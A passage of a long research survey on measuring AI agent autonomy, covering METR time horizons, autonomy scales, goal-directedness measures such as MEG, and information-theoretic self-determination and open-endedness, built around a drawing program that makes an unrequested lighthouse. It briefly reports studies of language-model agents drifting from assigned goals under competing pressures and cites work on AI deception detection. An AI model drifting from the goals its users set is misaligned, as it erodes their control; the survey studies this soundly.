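The best-known figure in discussions of agent autonomy, the *time horizon*, measures capability. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, publishes one for each model it tests. It pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time the professionals took. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

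A model's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that it is not the length of time agents can act autonomously. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, so a model with a two-hour horizon may work for much less than two hours. An agent can also work for much longer than its horizon. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and by the same reasoning a program that draws simple cards all night could have a very short horizon.

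The time horizon also doesn't measure how much supervision an agent needs. None of the tasks involves a back-and-forth with a person, according to a note for METR (2026) by one of the method's main authors. METR also chooses every task, so a high figure is no evidence that a model would choose anything for itself. Still, the time horizon is commonly misread as a measure of autonomy. For example, the subtitle of Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* calls the result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview "a new autonomy record".

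That result, roughly 16 hours, is the most recent entry on METR's chart, added in May 2026. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The uncertainty was already large for earlier models. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little evidence for an upper limit. METR (2026) also found a modelling mistake, and correcting it lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

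The figure also depends heavily on the kind of work. Horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's internal data to argue that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's models can handle has grown much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

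### How far the scales disagree

Lassiter and Bent compare four autonomy scales, each of which grades something different. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who adapted the levels of driving automation, grade an agent mainly by how many of its tasks it can do alone. Morris and colleagues grade it by the AI's role, and Feng and colleagues by the user's role. The OECD's scale has four levels, which depend on whether a person must approve an action, may step in to stop it, or has no part in it.

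Two of these scales use the word "consultant" for different parties. At level 2 of Morris and colleagues' scale, the AI is the consultant and contributes only when a person calls on it, while at level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scale, the person is the consultant and the AI runs the project. Someone who hears that a company uses AI "at the consultant level" can't tell whether the person or the AI is in charge without knowing which scale is meant.

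The scales also grade the same system very differently. Feng and colleagues' calculator agent could be at the top of their scale, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would probably put it at level 1 because it can do only one kind of task. Lassiter and Bent report the view that no fully autonomous agent is in operation yet, while Feng and colleagues list two existing systems at level 5, which they define as full autonomy.

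*Differences between Industrial Models of Autonomy and Systemic Models of Autonomy* (2016) disagrees even about what a scale should grade. Its levels, from 0 to 6, begin with whether a system can keep itself from falling apart. A ring of stones on a table is at level 0 because a gust of wind can destroy it. A vacuum cleaner may also be at level 0, but it rises to level 1 if the assessor treats the cleaner and its human users as one system, since people find vacuum cleaners useful and keep making more of them. The machine's grade can therefore rise without any reduction in supervision.

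### A scale that counts the system's own objectives

*Autonomy with regard to an Attribute* (2007) distinguishes two ideas of autonomy: how far an agent depends on others, and whether it generates its own goals. Supervision scales measure a form of dependence. An older scale by Bernard Zeigler is the exception among the level scales, because at its third level a system develops its own objectives. Adewumi and colleagues describe its first two levels as achieving the objectives people set and adapting to changes in the environment. Zeigler's *High autonomy systems* (1990) treated autonomy as a design goal that calls for both control theory and artificial intelligence.

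Adewumi and colleagues prefer this scale to the six driving levels because of its third level. They treat oversight as separate from a system's level, so a machine could reach level 3 under constant supervision. They call a level 3 system "fully autonomous" only if no responsible person oversees it.

It is difficult to tell when an objective is the system's own. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) describes an autonomous car that refuses to break traffic laws because the request conflicts with "the system's own goals", then explains that the developer permanently built in those goals. By Zeigler's standard, the car is still pursuing objectives set for it. The three levels include no test for deciding less obvious cases, such as an unrequested picture.

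### Grading the lighthouse program

Once the drawing program finishes its cards, it has no task and no supervisor. Suppose the designer can only switch it off.

On Feng and colleagues' scale, this makes her an observer and the program level 5. Even that requires reading the scale loosely, because they define a user as whoever made the initial request, and nobody requested the lighthouse. If the request for cards doesn't count, the picture has no user and the scale gives no grade. Their test doesn't help either, because the program can't succeed or fail without a task. If the designer changes one setting so that the program must ask before saving a new file, she becomes an approver and the program drops to level 4. But if she taps "yes" on her phone without looking, the lighthouse will be exactly the same as it would have been at level 5.

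The program could fit at least three levels on Mirsky's scale. It is at L5 if it can run without oversight in all conditions, and at L4 if the designer can override it. But if it can't recognise when to hand a decision back to her, the reasoning in *Agents of Chaos* would put it at L2. Its persistent mission is also unclear now that the cards are done.

Zheng and colleagues would grade the program's abilities and its permissions separately. A program that plans and completes tasks people define has abilities at about C3, so the company should allow it no more than A3, with somebody supervising. Leaving it alone all night under a few general rules looks more like A5. They would conclude that the program has more permission than its abilities justify, and would expect the company to take some away.

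So the designer can move the program up or down these scales without changing the drawing, although Mirsky's L3 also requires an ability that she can't switch on. She could also replace the lighthouse with random dots, or with a thirteenth card that a customer badly needed, without changing any of the grades. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which grades research systems from 0 to 5 by how much people intervene, warns that a level 5 system may produce trivial or incorrect work while a level 3 system makes an important discovery.

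### What the scales are good for

These scales are mostly meant to settle who is responsible for what a machine does. If the program had emailed its lighthouse to every customer overnight, the designer's company would need to know who should have been checking. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) uses Feng and colleagues' levels to decide where a person must check the work, who is accountable for each decision and how errors come to light. Zheng and colleagues describe failures at A3 as unwanted actions that a supervisor can still catch. They attribute failures at A4 mostly to mistakes in the goals and limits that people set beforehand, and failures at A5 to the organisation that delegated the authority.

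Having people decide the grade is an advantage for this use. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent has a separate level for each skill. It moves up only when it has shown competence and a person has recorded an authorisation, but the software demotes it automatically if its work gets worse. Feng and colleagues propose certificates in which an independent body states the highest level at which an agent may operate.

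*Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that the EU's AI Act and similar frameworks are wrong to treat autonomy as a matter of degree, because agentic systems differ from earlier software in their architecture. A scale can accommodate part of this objection, since its levels need not be equal steps. On Zheng and colleagues' scale, for example, the step from A3 to A4 is a change in kind, because people stop supervising the work as it happens.

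A more practical weakness is that these scales describe planned supervision. Feng and colleagues point out that a level 4 agent that needs only a simple approval to start making money may be about as risky as a level 5 agent that needs none. They also worry that bored users will approve whatever they are shown. Only records of how people actually supervise their agents can confirm this.

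## Measuring goal-directedness

Supervision scales give the drawing program the same grade whether it draws random dots or a lighthouse, but a measure of goal-directedness should distinguish the two. The best-developed measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), builds on Dennett's test of whether assuming a goal helps someone predict a system's behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this test into a number by specifying how to derive predictions from a goal and how to score them.

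### How MEG works

Their running example is a mouse that starts in the middle of a grid. A piece of cheese lies to its left or its right with equal probability. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, and it moves one way or the other. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a *utility function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number according to how well it satisfies the supposed goal. Here, getting the cheese counts as +1 and missing it as −1.
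2. List the average utilities the mouse could achieve, which run from −1 to +1. For each one, find the *policy* (a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation) that achieves this average and is otherwise as random as possible. Entropy is a measure of randomness, and the policy with the most entropy assumes the least about the mouse beyond its goal.
3. From this family of policies, pick the one that best predicts what the mouse actually does.
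4. Subtract the score that a uniform guess would get, which treats all the options as equally likely.

The family in the second step covers every level of skill, so a clumsy mouse can still count as pursuing cheese. As a formula:

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log (1 / |dom(D)|) ) ]

Here π is the mouse's actual policy, U is the utility function, and Π_U is the family of policies from the second step. The sum runs over the system's decisions D. Pa_D is the information available to the system when it makes a decision, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. E_π is the average over the system's actual behavior. Because of the logarithm, a prediction scores higher the more probability it assigned to what happened.

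With a single decision, every policy in the family chooses an option with probability proportional to e raised to the power β times the option's expected utility. β expresses how strongly the utility governs the choice. When β is zero, the mouse is equally likely to take either option, and as β grows without limit, the probability that it takes the better option approaches 1.

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best predictor in the family also puts 80% on the cheese, making it four times as likely as the other option, so β = log 2. With base-2 logarithms, this predictor's average score is 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2, or about −0.72 bits. A uniform guess scores log₂ 0.5 = −1, so the difference is about 0.28 bits. MacDermott and colleagues give 0.19 because they use natural logarithms. Dividing the unrounded value, about 0.193, by the natural logarithm of 2,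 about 0.693, converts it to 0.28 bits.

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | MEG in bits |
|---|---|
| Always | 1 |
| 80% of the time | 0.28 |
| 50% of the time | 0 |
| 20% of the time | 0.28 |
| Never | 1 |

The last two rows look odd because a mouse that never goes near the cheese scores as high as one that always does. The scores match because avoiding the cheese every time is no more likely to be an accident than finding it every time. MacDermott and colleagues point out that scores could be given a minus sign when behaviour does worse than chance, but they leave the measure unsigned for simplicity.

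They also prove that changing the units of the utility function doesn't change the score, and that a system always scores zero for outcomes it can't affect. The highest possible score rises with the number of decisions and the number of options in each, so ten two-way decisions can score up to 10 bits. They interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one, and a longer record can contain more evidence. A designer therefore can't conclude that the drawing program is more goal-directed than a mouse just because it scores higher over a whole night than the mouse does in one move.

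A thermostat that reliably turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm would score near the maximum for its on-off decisions. This is correct under Dennett's understanding of goal-directedness, but it also shows that a high score implies little about the other criteria of autonomy.

### When nobody knows the goal

The designer doesn't know what the lighthouse was for, if anything. For such cases, MacDermott and colleagues compute the score for every utility function in some class and take the highest. The observer can define the class by naming the *target variables*, the features of the world that the system might care about, and including every utility function over them. If the only target variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are three functions to try: the mouse likes getting the cheese, dislikes it or is indifferent. Any other function is one of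 these in different units.

Larger problems have too many possible utility functions to try them all, so MacDermott and colleagues represented the utility function with a small neural network and adjusted the network until the predictions stopped improving. They tested this in CliffWorld, a four-by-ten grid in which an agent walks from one corner to another beside a cliff while wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. An agent that moved at random 10% of the time scored 2.4 for the environment's actual reward, but 26.1 when the algorithm could choose the utility function. When the agent moved at random 90% of the time, both scores fell below 0.1.

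A second test used an easier task, with four goal squares instead of one. The score for the real reward dropped from 37.8 to 18.9, because success is weaker evidence of trying when there are more ways to succeed. The score for the best-fitting goal the algorithm found stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and the algorithm found that the narrower goal of reaching only those squares predicted its path better than the reward it was optimising. The search can also miss the best function. With one goal square, it found one that scored 34.3, although the real reward scored 37.8.

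### Recognising optimised behaviour without naming the goal

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask whether a policy resembles those that result from optimising for some goal. They produce policies in three ways. The first picks a policy at random. The second picks a reward function at random and finds a near-optimal policy for it. The third puts the reward in only a few places, so that doing well requires looking many steps ahead. They define a policy's goal-directedness as the probability that one of the more demanding methods produces it, divided by the probability that a less demanding method does.

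Nobody can calculate these probabilities directly for a realistic system, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to predict which method produced a policy. If each method produced half of the policies and the classifier assigns a 90% probability that a policy came from optimisation, the policy scores 0.9 / 0.1, or 9.

Xu and Rivera first tried this on 10,000 small artificial worlds with ten states and four actions each. The most useful clue was whether the policy chose actions that left it in the same state. Optimised policies did this less often than random ones, and they tended to move to states from which they could reach more other states. For a language model, Xu and Rivera needed a substitute for reward. They trained copies of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems, giving some copies feedback on every piece of the text and others on a single piece chosen at random. They then gave the classifier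 the models' *activations*, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes text. The classifier distinguished the two kinds of training even in models trained on a different set of problems, and it placed models with feedback on ten pieces in between.

The classifier for the artificial worlds detects something recognisably like pursuing a goal. The link to goal pursuit is much weaker for the language model, because a model that got feedback on one random piece of text per problem has not obviously learned to look further ahead than the others. The language model's classifier may only be detecting how much feedback a model received. Xu and Rivera call the evidence preliminary.

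### Do language models use the abilities they have?

A system can fail at a task because it isn't able to do it or because it doesn't try very hard. MEG allows for clumsiness, but it still gives a clumsy system a low score. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by asking how fully a model uses its abilities for a goal that someone gives it. Their formula is:

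GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of abilities − random performance)

A model scores 1 if it performs as well as its abilities allow, even if the result is poor, and 0 if it does no better than random choice. Suppose someone asks a model to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Towers of two randomly chosen blocks average 15 cm. The model is good enough at measuring blocks to reach 17 cm on average, but its towers average only 16 cm. Its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.5.

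The difficulty is estimating what a model would achieve if it fully used its abilities. Everitt and colleagues chose tasks that break down into parts, tested each model on the parts separately, and simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it performed each part as well as it had separately. The models worked in a text-only world of three to five blocks. They could measure a block as often as they liked, but each measurement had a random error, so a good estimate needed several. In one task they had to find and stack the two tallest blocks. In others they had to sort the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes while the environment replaced a fifth of their actions with random ones and interrupted them with extracts from Wikipedia.

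Most of the eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic fell short of full goal-directedness, mainly because they gathered too little information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but did not. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, but it did no better than other models when it also had to work out the arrangement, so its goal-directedness was low despite its skill at building. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities.

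The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, and the order largely held in two checks modelled on tests of human persistence. One of these checks recorded whether a model would rebuild a tower after it fell. The consistent ranking suggests that the score reflects a stable property of each model. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse. All eight models are now old, so we can learn little about current systems from their scores, but the method would work on newer ones.

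Everitt and colleagues note that they tested only the goal in the prompt. A model that measures each block once may also be pursuing a goal it acquired in training, such as finishing quickly or keeping its answers short. Its apparent lack of effort could then be a compromise between the two goals. Their method also can't score the lighthouse, because nobody gave the program a task. But the designer could request a similar picture and see how carefully the program draws it. It would be interesting if the program redrew crooked towers ten times when nobody had asked for a lighthouse but only twice when someone had.

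### Looking inside the system

A model may fail to reach a goal because it is mistaken about where the goal is. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues tried to detect such mistakes in GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI model, as it moved through grids of up to 15 by 15 squares to a marked goal. They used *probes*, small networks trained to reconstruct information from a model's activations. The probes recovered an approximate map of each grid, placing the agent and the goal on average less than two squares from their true positions.

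On average, about 58% of the agent's wrong moves were right moves on the blurred map decoded from its activations. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from a poor picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The figure probably overstates the case somewhat, because two moves are often equally good on a grid and some wrong moves will match the map by luck. The true grid also predicted the agent's moves slightly better overall than the decoded map did. When the researchers altered activations to shift the goal, the agent's choices didn't change until they altered all the layers at once instead of just one, so the probes may read information that the agent doesn't use in that form.

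One experiment by Arghal and colleagues resembles the lighthouse puzzle. In some grids the agent had to pick up a key to open a door, and it did so every time. When they removed the door and left the now useless key, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. An observer who saw only one of these runs might conclude that the agent liked keys. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from games during training that keys go with progress, and that the instruction to reach the goal did not fully suppress the habit.

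Agents can also drift from their goals over time. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving agents a goal and then exposing them to pressures towards competing ones. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (pieces of text), but every model drifted to some extent. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns already in the text. If a program runs all night, its own earlier pictures could eventually influence it more than its instructions do.

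*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (2026) sets out a broader test, which scores a system on purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence. Lassiter and Bent score purpose by checking whether the system keeps its goal when instructions are ambiguous or when someone tries to divert it. The test could help a regulator decide how much oversight a system needs, but it is still largely unvalidated.

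### Are goals in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They start with versions of the mouse example in which there is no cheese, a stone replaces the mouse, or a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. In each case, moving at random works as well as anything else, so an observer can't tell random movement from the pursuit of a goal. These cases are a weak objection to MEG because it gives a score of zero when a system's choices make no difference to the utility, and MacDermott and colleagues explicitly treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal rather than evidence that there is none.

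Their point about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or anything that stops it being hungry. If the grid contains one piece of cheese, all three goals predict the same moves and get the same score. Similarly, the drawing program may have been trying to draw a lighthouse, a tall building, or whatever would fill the space left on the canvas. An experimenter can separate some of these goals by changing the situation, for example by offering the mouse a biscuit, but no situation will separate every possible description.

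Other agents make goal-directedness even harder to measure. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what it expects the other to do, which depends on what the other expects of it. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the calculations quickly become impossible, and that measuring each mouse as if it were alone would give the wrong answer.

Rajcic and Søgaard don't think that looking inside the system solves the problem either. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and tried to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. They did no better than chance, and they conclude that networks don't encode goals directly. This is rather weak evidence. Separately trained networks can do the same job with quite different weights, so comparing raw weights is a demanding test, and Arghal and colleagues did recover the approximate position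 of a goal from the activations of a single model. Rajcic and Søgaard's other argument against internal evidence seems stronger to me, and it doesn't depend on an experiment. What a goal is depends partly on the world outside the system, so a mouse may search only for something yellow and still be searching for cheese.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a further problem with language models. People can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or safety, and can then work out from its behaviour what it believes. They often don't know what a language model wants or what it believes. If the drawing program leaves a tower crooked, it may not have the goal of drawing straight towers, or it may not have detected that this one leans.

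Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures only how well a system fits the model an observer has chosen for it. Dennett holds that several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts well in its context.

The best reply is that this dependence does not make the score arbitrary. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but two people who use the same frame will measure the same speed. Similarly, observers who agree on the options, the target variables and the utility function will get the same MEG score from the same behaviour, and a badly chosen goal will predict badly whoever chose it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes this reply, arguing that the measure makes the interpretation explicit. Rajcic and Søgaard are themselves open to using such measures as heuristics, if people state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

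*The Veto Variable* acknowledges a limitation of the reply. A high score shows that some objective describes the behaviour well, but not that this objective is the agent's own. The score is therefore enough if the designer only wants to know whether the program was pursuing anything, but it isn't evidence of self-government.

### How purposeless output scores

Random dots score close to zero, as they should, because no goal is better than a uniform guess at predicting where the next dot will land. This holds as long as the designer has enough dots and doesn't tailor the goal to them.

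Uninstructed output can score anything from zero to the maximum, because the MEG formula does not depend on who set the goal. A program gets the same score for a lighthouse that a customer ordered as for an identical one that nobody ordered, if it made the same choices in the same circumstances.

Autotelic activity can score very high once somebody guesses the right goal. Suppose a program's goal is to draw a lighthouse in exactly nine lines. It makes forty drafts, keeps the twenty that have nine lines, and deletes the rest. The nine-line goal predicts all forty decisions, for a score of 40 bits. If the designer guesses instead that the program keeps the tallest lighthouses, and height is unrelated to the number of lines, the score will be near zero, and she could easily conclude that the program is drawing aimlessly.

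Even a correct guess about the program's goal can't show that its activity is autotelic, or done for its own sake. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, it will appear at least as goal-directed towards the nearer outcome. Suppose the program draws nine-line lighthouses to please a customer who likes them, and can affect him only through the pictures. It will score at least as high for producing the pictures as for pleasing him. A program that draws them for their own sake could score the same.

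Training defaults can also score high, because MEG compares how well a goal predicts behaviour with how well a uniform guess does, and a firm habit is far from uniform. A program that draws lighthouses whenever it has a free choice looks strongly directed towards the goal of drawing lighthouses. Everitt and colleagues mention a distinction from psychology that would help here, between habits, which are relatively insensitive to the value of their results, and goal-directed behaviour, which depends on that value.

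### The danger of fitting a goal afterwards

Almost any behaviour can look purposeful if someone chooses the goal after seeing it. In the extreme case, the goal is to do exactly what the system did. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions if the class of utility functions is rich enough. They therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would not be very informative.

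The designer comes close to this mistake if she uses the finished picture as her target variable, since the picture is little more than a record of the program's strokes. The hypothesis that the program wanted to produce exactly the image it produced fits the strokes perfectly, but it would fit equally well if the program had produced a canvas of dots. She would do better to use a coarser feature that the program could have gotten wrong, such as whether the tower is upright.

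Less extreme searches are also risky. Suppose the program makes ten two-way decisions by tossing a coin, and the designer tests 100 unrelated goals against the log. There is about a two in three chance that at least one goal will match nine or more of the decisions. Matching nine scores 5.3 bits, which seems high for random decisions. But specifying which of the 100 goals she means takes about 6.6 bits, more than the goal saves in predicting the decisions. Penalizing complicated goals in this way is one remedy that MacDermott and colleagues mention. Another is to choose the goal using half of the log and score it on the other half, where a goal fitted to coin tosses will do no better than chance.

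The designer has to change the effects of a program's actions to expose a habit, because the habit will persist in new data from the same setting. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such interventions might separate true goals from ones that merely happen to fit, and *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes similar tests to distinguish the appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores one. For example, the designer could alter the drawing software so that every stroke produces two lines. A program that was only repeating a familiar sequence of nine strokes would then draw eighteen lines and stop, while one whose goal was nine lines would have to notice the change and look for another way to draw them.

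## Measuring self-determination and open-endedness

Measures of self-determination and open-endedness don't require a guess about a system's goal, whereas calculating MEG requires guessing a goal or at least the features of the world that a goal might concern. Self-determination is the extent to which a system's own past, rather than its surroundings, determines what it does next. A system is open-ended if an observer keeps learning something new from its output.

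### How much a system's past tells us about its next state

Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, made what they called a tentative proposal for measuring self-determination. They divide the world into a system and its environment and let both change in steps. Their measure is:

A_m = I(S_{n+1}; S_n | E_n, …, E_{n−m}) = H(S_{n+1} | E_n, …, E_{n−m}) − H(S_{n+1} | S_n, E_n, …, E_{n−m})

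S_n is the state of the system at step n, E_n is the state of the environment, and m sets how far back the record of the environment goes. H is entropy, or uncertainty, measured here in bits (a fair coin toss has one bit), and the vertical bar means "given". The first term on the right is an observer's uncertainty about the system's next state when she knows only the environment. The second is her remaining uncertainty once she also knows the system's present state. The difference, the *conditional mutual information*, is how much she learns about the next state from the system's present state, beyond what she already knew from the environment.

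An outdoor lamp with a light sensor shows why the formula has to include the environment. If the lamp is on at 2:00 a.m., it will almost certainly be on at 2:01, so its past predicts its future. But anyone who knows how dark it is can already predict whether the lamp is on. The lamp's past adds nothing to that prediction, so the lamp scores zero.

In a constant environment, knowing the surroundings doesn't help anyone predict changes, and the formula reduces to H(S_{n+1}) − H(S_{n+1} | S_n). Suppose that a drawing program produces only lighthouses and windmills, and consider four ways in which it might choose between them:

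| How the program chooses | Uncertainty without its past | Uncertainty with its past | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It tosses a fair internal coin for every picture | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| It repeats its last subject 90% of the time | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| It alternates, and nobody knows which came first | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| It always repeats its first subject, and nobody knows which that was | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

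The coin-tossing program is completely unpredictable, and nothing outside it determines what it draws, but it scores zero because its own past doesn't determine what it draws either. The alternating program is a two-state oscillator, like a blinking light, and it gets the highest score possible for a system with two states. So neither unpredictability nor self-determination is enough for autonomy. The designer may be surprised to find a lighthouse, but a coin could have surprised her just as much. If she finds that each night's pictures follow strictly from the previous night's, she may have found only a more complicated oscillator.

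The oscillator's score also depends on what the observer knows. If she knows that the odd-numbered pictures are lighthouses, she can predict every picture without looking at the previous one, and the score drops to zero. One way to avoid this is to use long-run frequencies instead of an observer's knowledge at a particular step. The oscillator spends half its time in each state, so it scores one bit whatever the observer knows.

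### Systems that change their surroundings

This measure works well only if the system can't influence its environment. Suppose the program writes "next: windmill" in a notes file, loses its context, and then reads the file. If the designer counts the file as part of the environment, she can predict the windmill from the environment alone and the program scores zero, even though it wrote the note. For a system with full control over its environment, Bertschinger and colleagues therefore leave the environment out and use A* = I(S_{n+1}; S_n). The designer could count the file as part of the program, but then the score depends on where she draws the boundary.

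That boundary isn't always obvious. Bertschinger and colleagues tried their measure on *gliders* in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A glider is a pattern that travels across the grid, so the cells that make it up change, and somebody has to decide which ones are the system at each step.

Most agents both affect their environment and are affected by it, so a record of what happened can't show whether the agent or the environment produced a correlation. Bertschinger and colleagues define a causal version of the measure for cases in which the observer knows how the parts interact. Even this version is problematic when the system and the environment act jointly. Suppose a random outside signal determines at every step whether the program keeps its subject or switches. Neither the last picture nor the signal alone helps predict the next picture, but together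 they determine it completely. For this program, A_0 is one bit and A* is zero.

*Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* (Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues, 2022) deals with this by splitting the information about an agent's next state into four parts: what only the agent's state supplies, what only the environment supplies, what either would supply (the shared part), and what only the two together supply (the joint part). A_0 adds the agent's own part to the joint part, while A* adds the agent's own part to the shared part, which is why they disagree about the program with the random signal. Ingel and colleagues tracked these quantities in agents during training. One agent collected food on a five-by-five grid, and another had to memorise and repeat a sequence of actions. Some of the parts correlated strongly with the agents'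 reward and with how their behaviour held up when the researchers disturbed their observations. An agent that reacts to what it sees may get as much reward as one that relies on memory, so reward alone can't distinguish them.

Seth (2010), in *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality*, offers a version that is easier to apply to ordinary measurements, such as a robot's speed. *Granger causality* is a statistical method in which one series of measurements counts as a cause of another if its past helps predict the other. Seth applies this test to a variable's own past. The variable has high G-autonomy if adding its own past to a regression that already includes the past of outside variables greatly reduces the prediction errors. In a simple model of predation, evolutionary adaptation raised G-autonomy.

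Seth's approach and the information-theoretic one are closely related. In *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, Barnett, Barrett and Seth proved that Granger causality is equivalent to *transfer entropy*, a form of conditional mutual information, when the variables follow a normal distribution. For other distributions, the two can give different results. In its usual linear form, Seth's method would find nothing in the program with the random signal, because the next picture depends on a combination of two causes that no weighted sum can express.

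### The same behaviour from different networks

A measure based only on behaviour may miss differences in how systems produce it. Albantakis (2021) tested this in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, using artificial networks with at most four internal units between their sensors and motors. The networks evolved by simulated mutation and selection to follow a winding path on which symbols marked the left and right turns. In the easiest version, each symbol always meant the same turn. In two harder versions, the meanings changed from one trial to the next, so a network did best if it could learn what the symbols meant and remember it.

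Albantakis ran 50 separate evolutions for each version and compared the 97 resulting networks that completed every path. She calculated the observational form of A_m from recordings of the networks' activity. For the causal form, she worked out how each network would respond if set to each of its possible states, including states it never entered during the task.

The observational score was close to zero bits in the easy version and about one bit in both harder ones. It hardly varied among networks that evolved for the same version, while the causal score varied considerably. Albantakis concludes that the observational measure mostly reflects the task's requirements, while the causal measure also reflects how a particular network is built. If the causal measure is the right one, two systems can behave identically and still differ widely in autonomy, and it would be impossible to detect the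 difference from a log of finished pictures.

The single bit in the harder versions is only modest evidence of self-determination. In the version with two changing symbols, it is probably the network's memory of which symbol means "left" in that trial, which the network learned from its environment. An observer with a longer record of the environment could work out the same fact, and the score might fall to zero. Albantakis warns that with a long enough record, the measure may capture only random noise inside the system. For example, if the program that always repeats its first subject chose that subject by a coin toss, the choice could not be predicted from any record of its surroundings, and the program would get a full score for storing a random result.

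*Autonomy* (Bertschinger, 2009), a short report on the earlier proposal, also describes this kind of autonomy as closely related to memory. Albantakis thinks it can be reasonable to discount memory for some purposes, but wrong to do so altogether, because memory frees a system from its immediate situation. This seems right, since an employee who acts on what she learned last year is less controlled by her immediate situation than one who only reacts to it, even though what she learned also came from outside.

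She also measured the share of each action's direct causes that came from the internal units rather than the sensors. This is perhaps the measure closest to the everyday idea of acting from within, but it did not correlate with any of the other measures of autonomy. One network had a high share but low self-determination, and another had a low share but moderate self-determination.

### Scoring a language-model agent

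These measures suit systems with few states, but a language-model agent has vastly more, because its state includes everything in its context and memory files. While its context is filling up, most of the text at one step is still there at the next, so its current state predicts much of its next state. An agent could score very highly for this reason alone, like the program that repeats its first subject.

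The designer would do better to use a coarser description, such as the subject of each picture, but then she has very little data. Suppose her log holds 33 pictures, each with a different subject. That gives her 32 steps from one picture to the next, and no subject is followed by more than one other. The past therefore seems to determine the future completely, and simple counting gives a score of log₂ 32, or 5 bits. A program that picked subjects at random from a long list would probably get a similar score. She can expose the error by shuffling the pictures and calculating the score again. The shuffled log also scores 5 bits, so the original score is no evidence that the order meant anything.

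She also cannot set a language model to each of its possible states, as Albantakis could with four-unit networks. But she can make single changes, such as deleting its notes about a customer, and see whether the next picture is different.

*Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, introduces information measures for self-determination and for how far a system's surroundings leave its behaviour undetermined. It illustrates them in a toy world, the Game of Life. Work on language-model agents that choose their own tasks can be much less formal. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) call the evaluation of such agents an open challenge and describe theirs in words instead of scores.

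### The formal definition of open-endedness

An oscillator is dull because anyone who has watched it for a moment has nothing left to learn from it. Measures of self-determination can't detect this, but the definition of open-endedness given by Hughes and colleagues can, because it includes an observer who learns. Let ℓ(t, T) be the error she makes if she has seen the first t outputs and tries to predict output number T, and let E stand for the average over any randomness in the output. The system is *novel* if some later output is always harder to predict:

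for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

It is *learnable* if seeing more outputs always makes a given later one easier to predict:

for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

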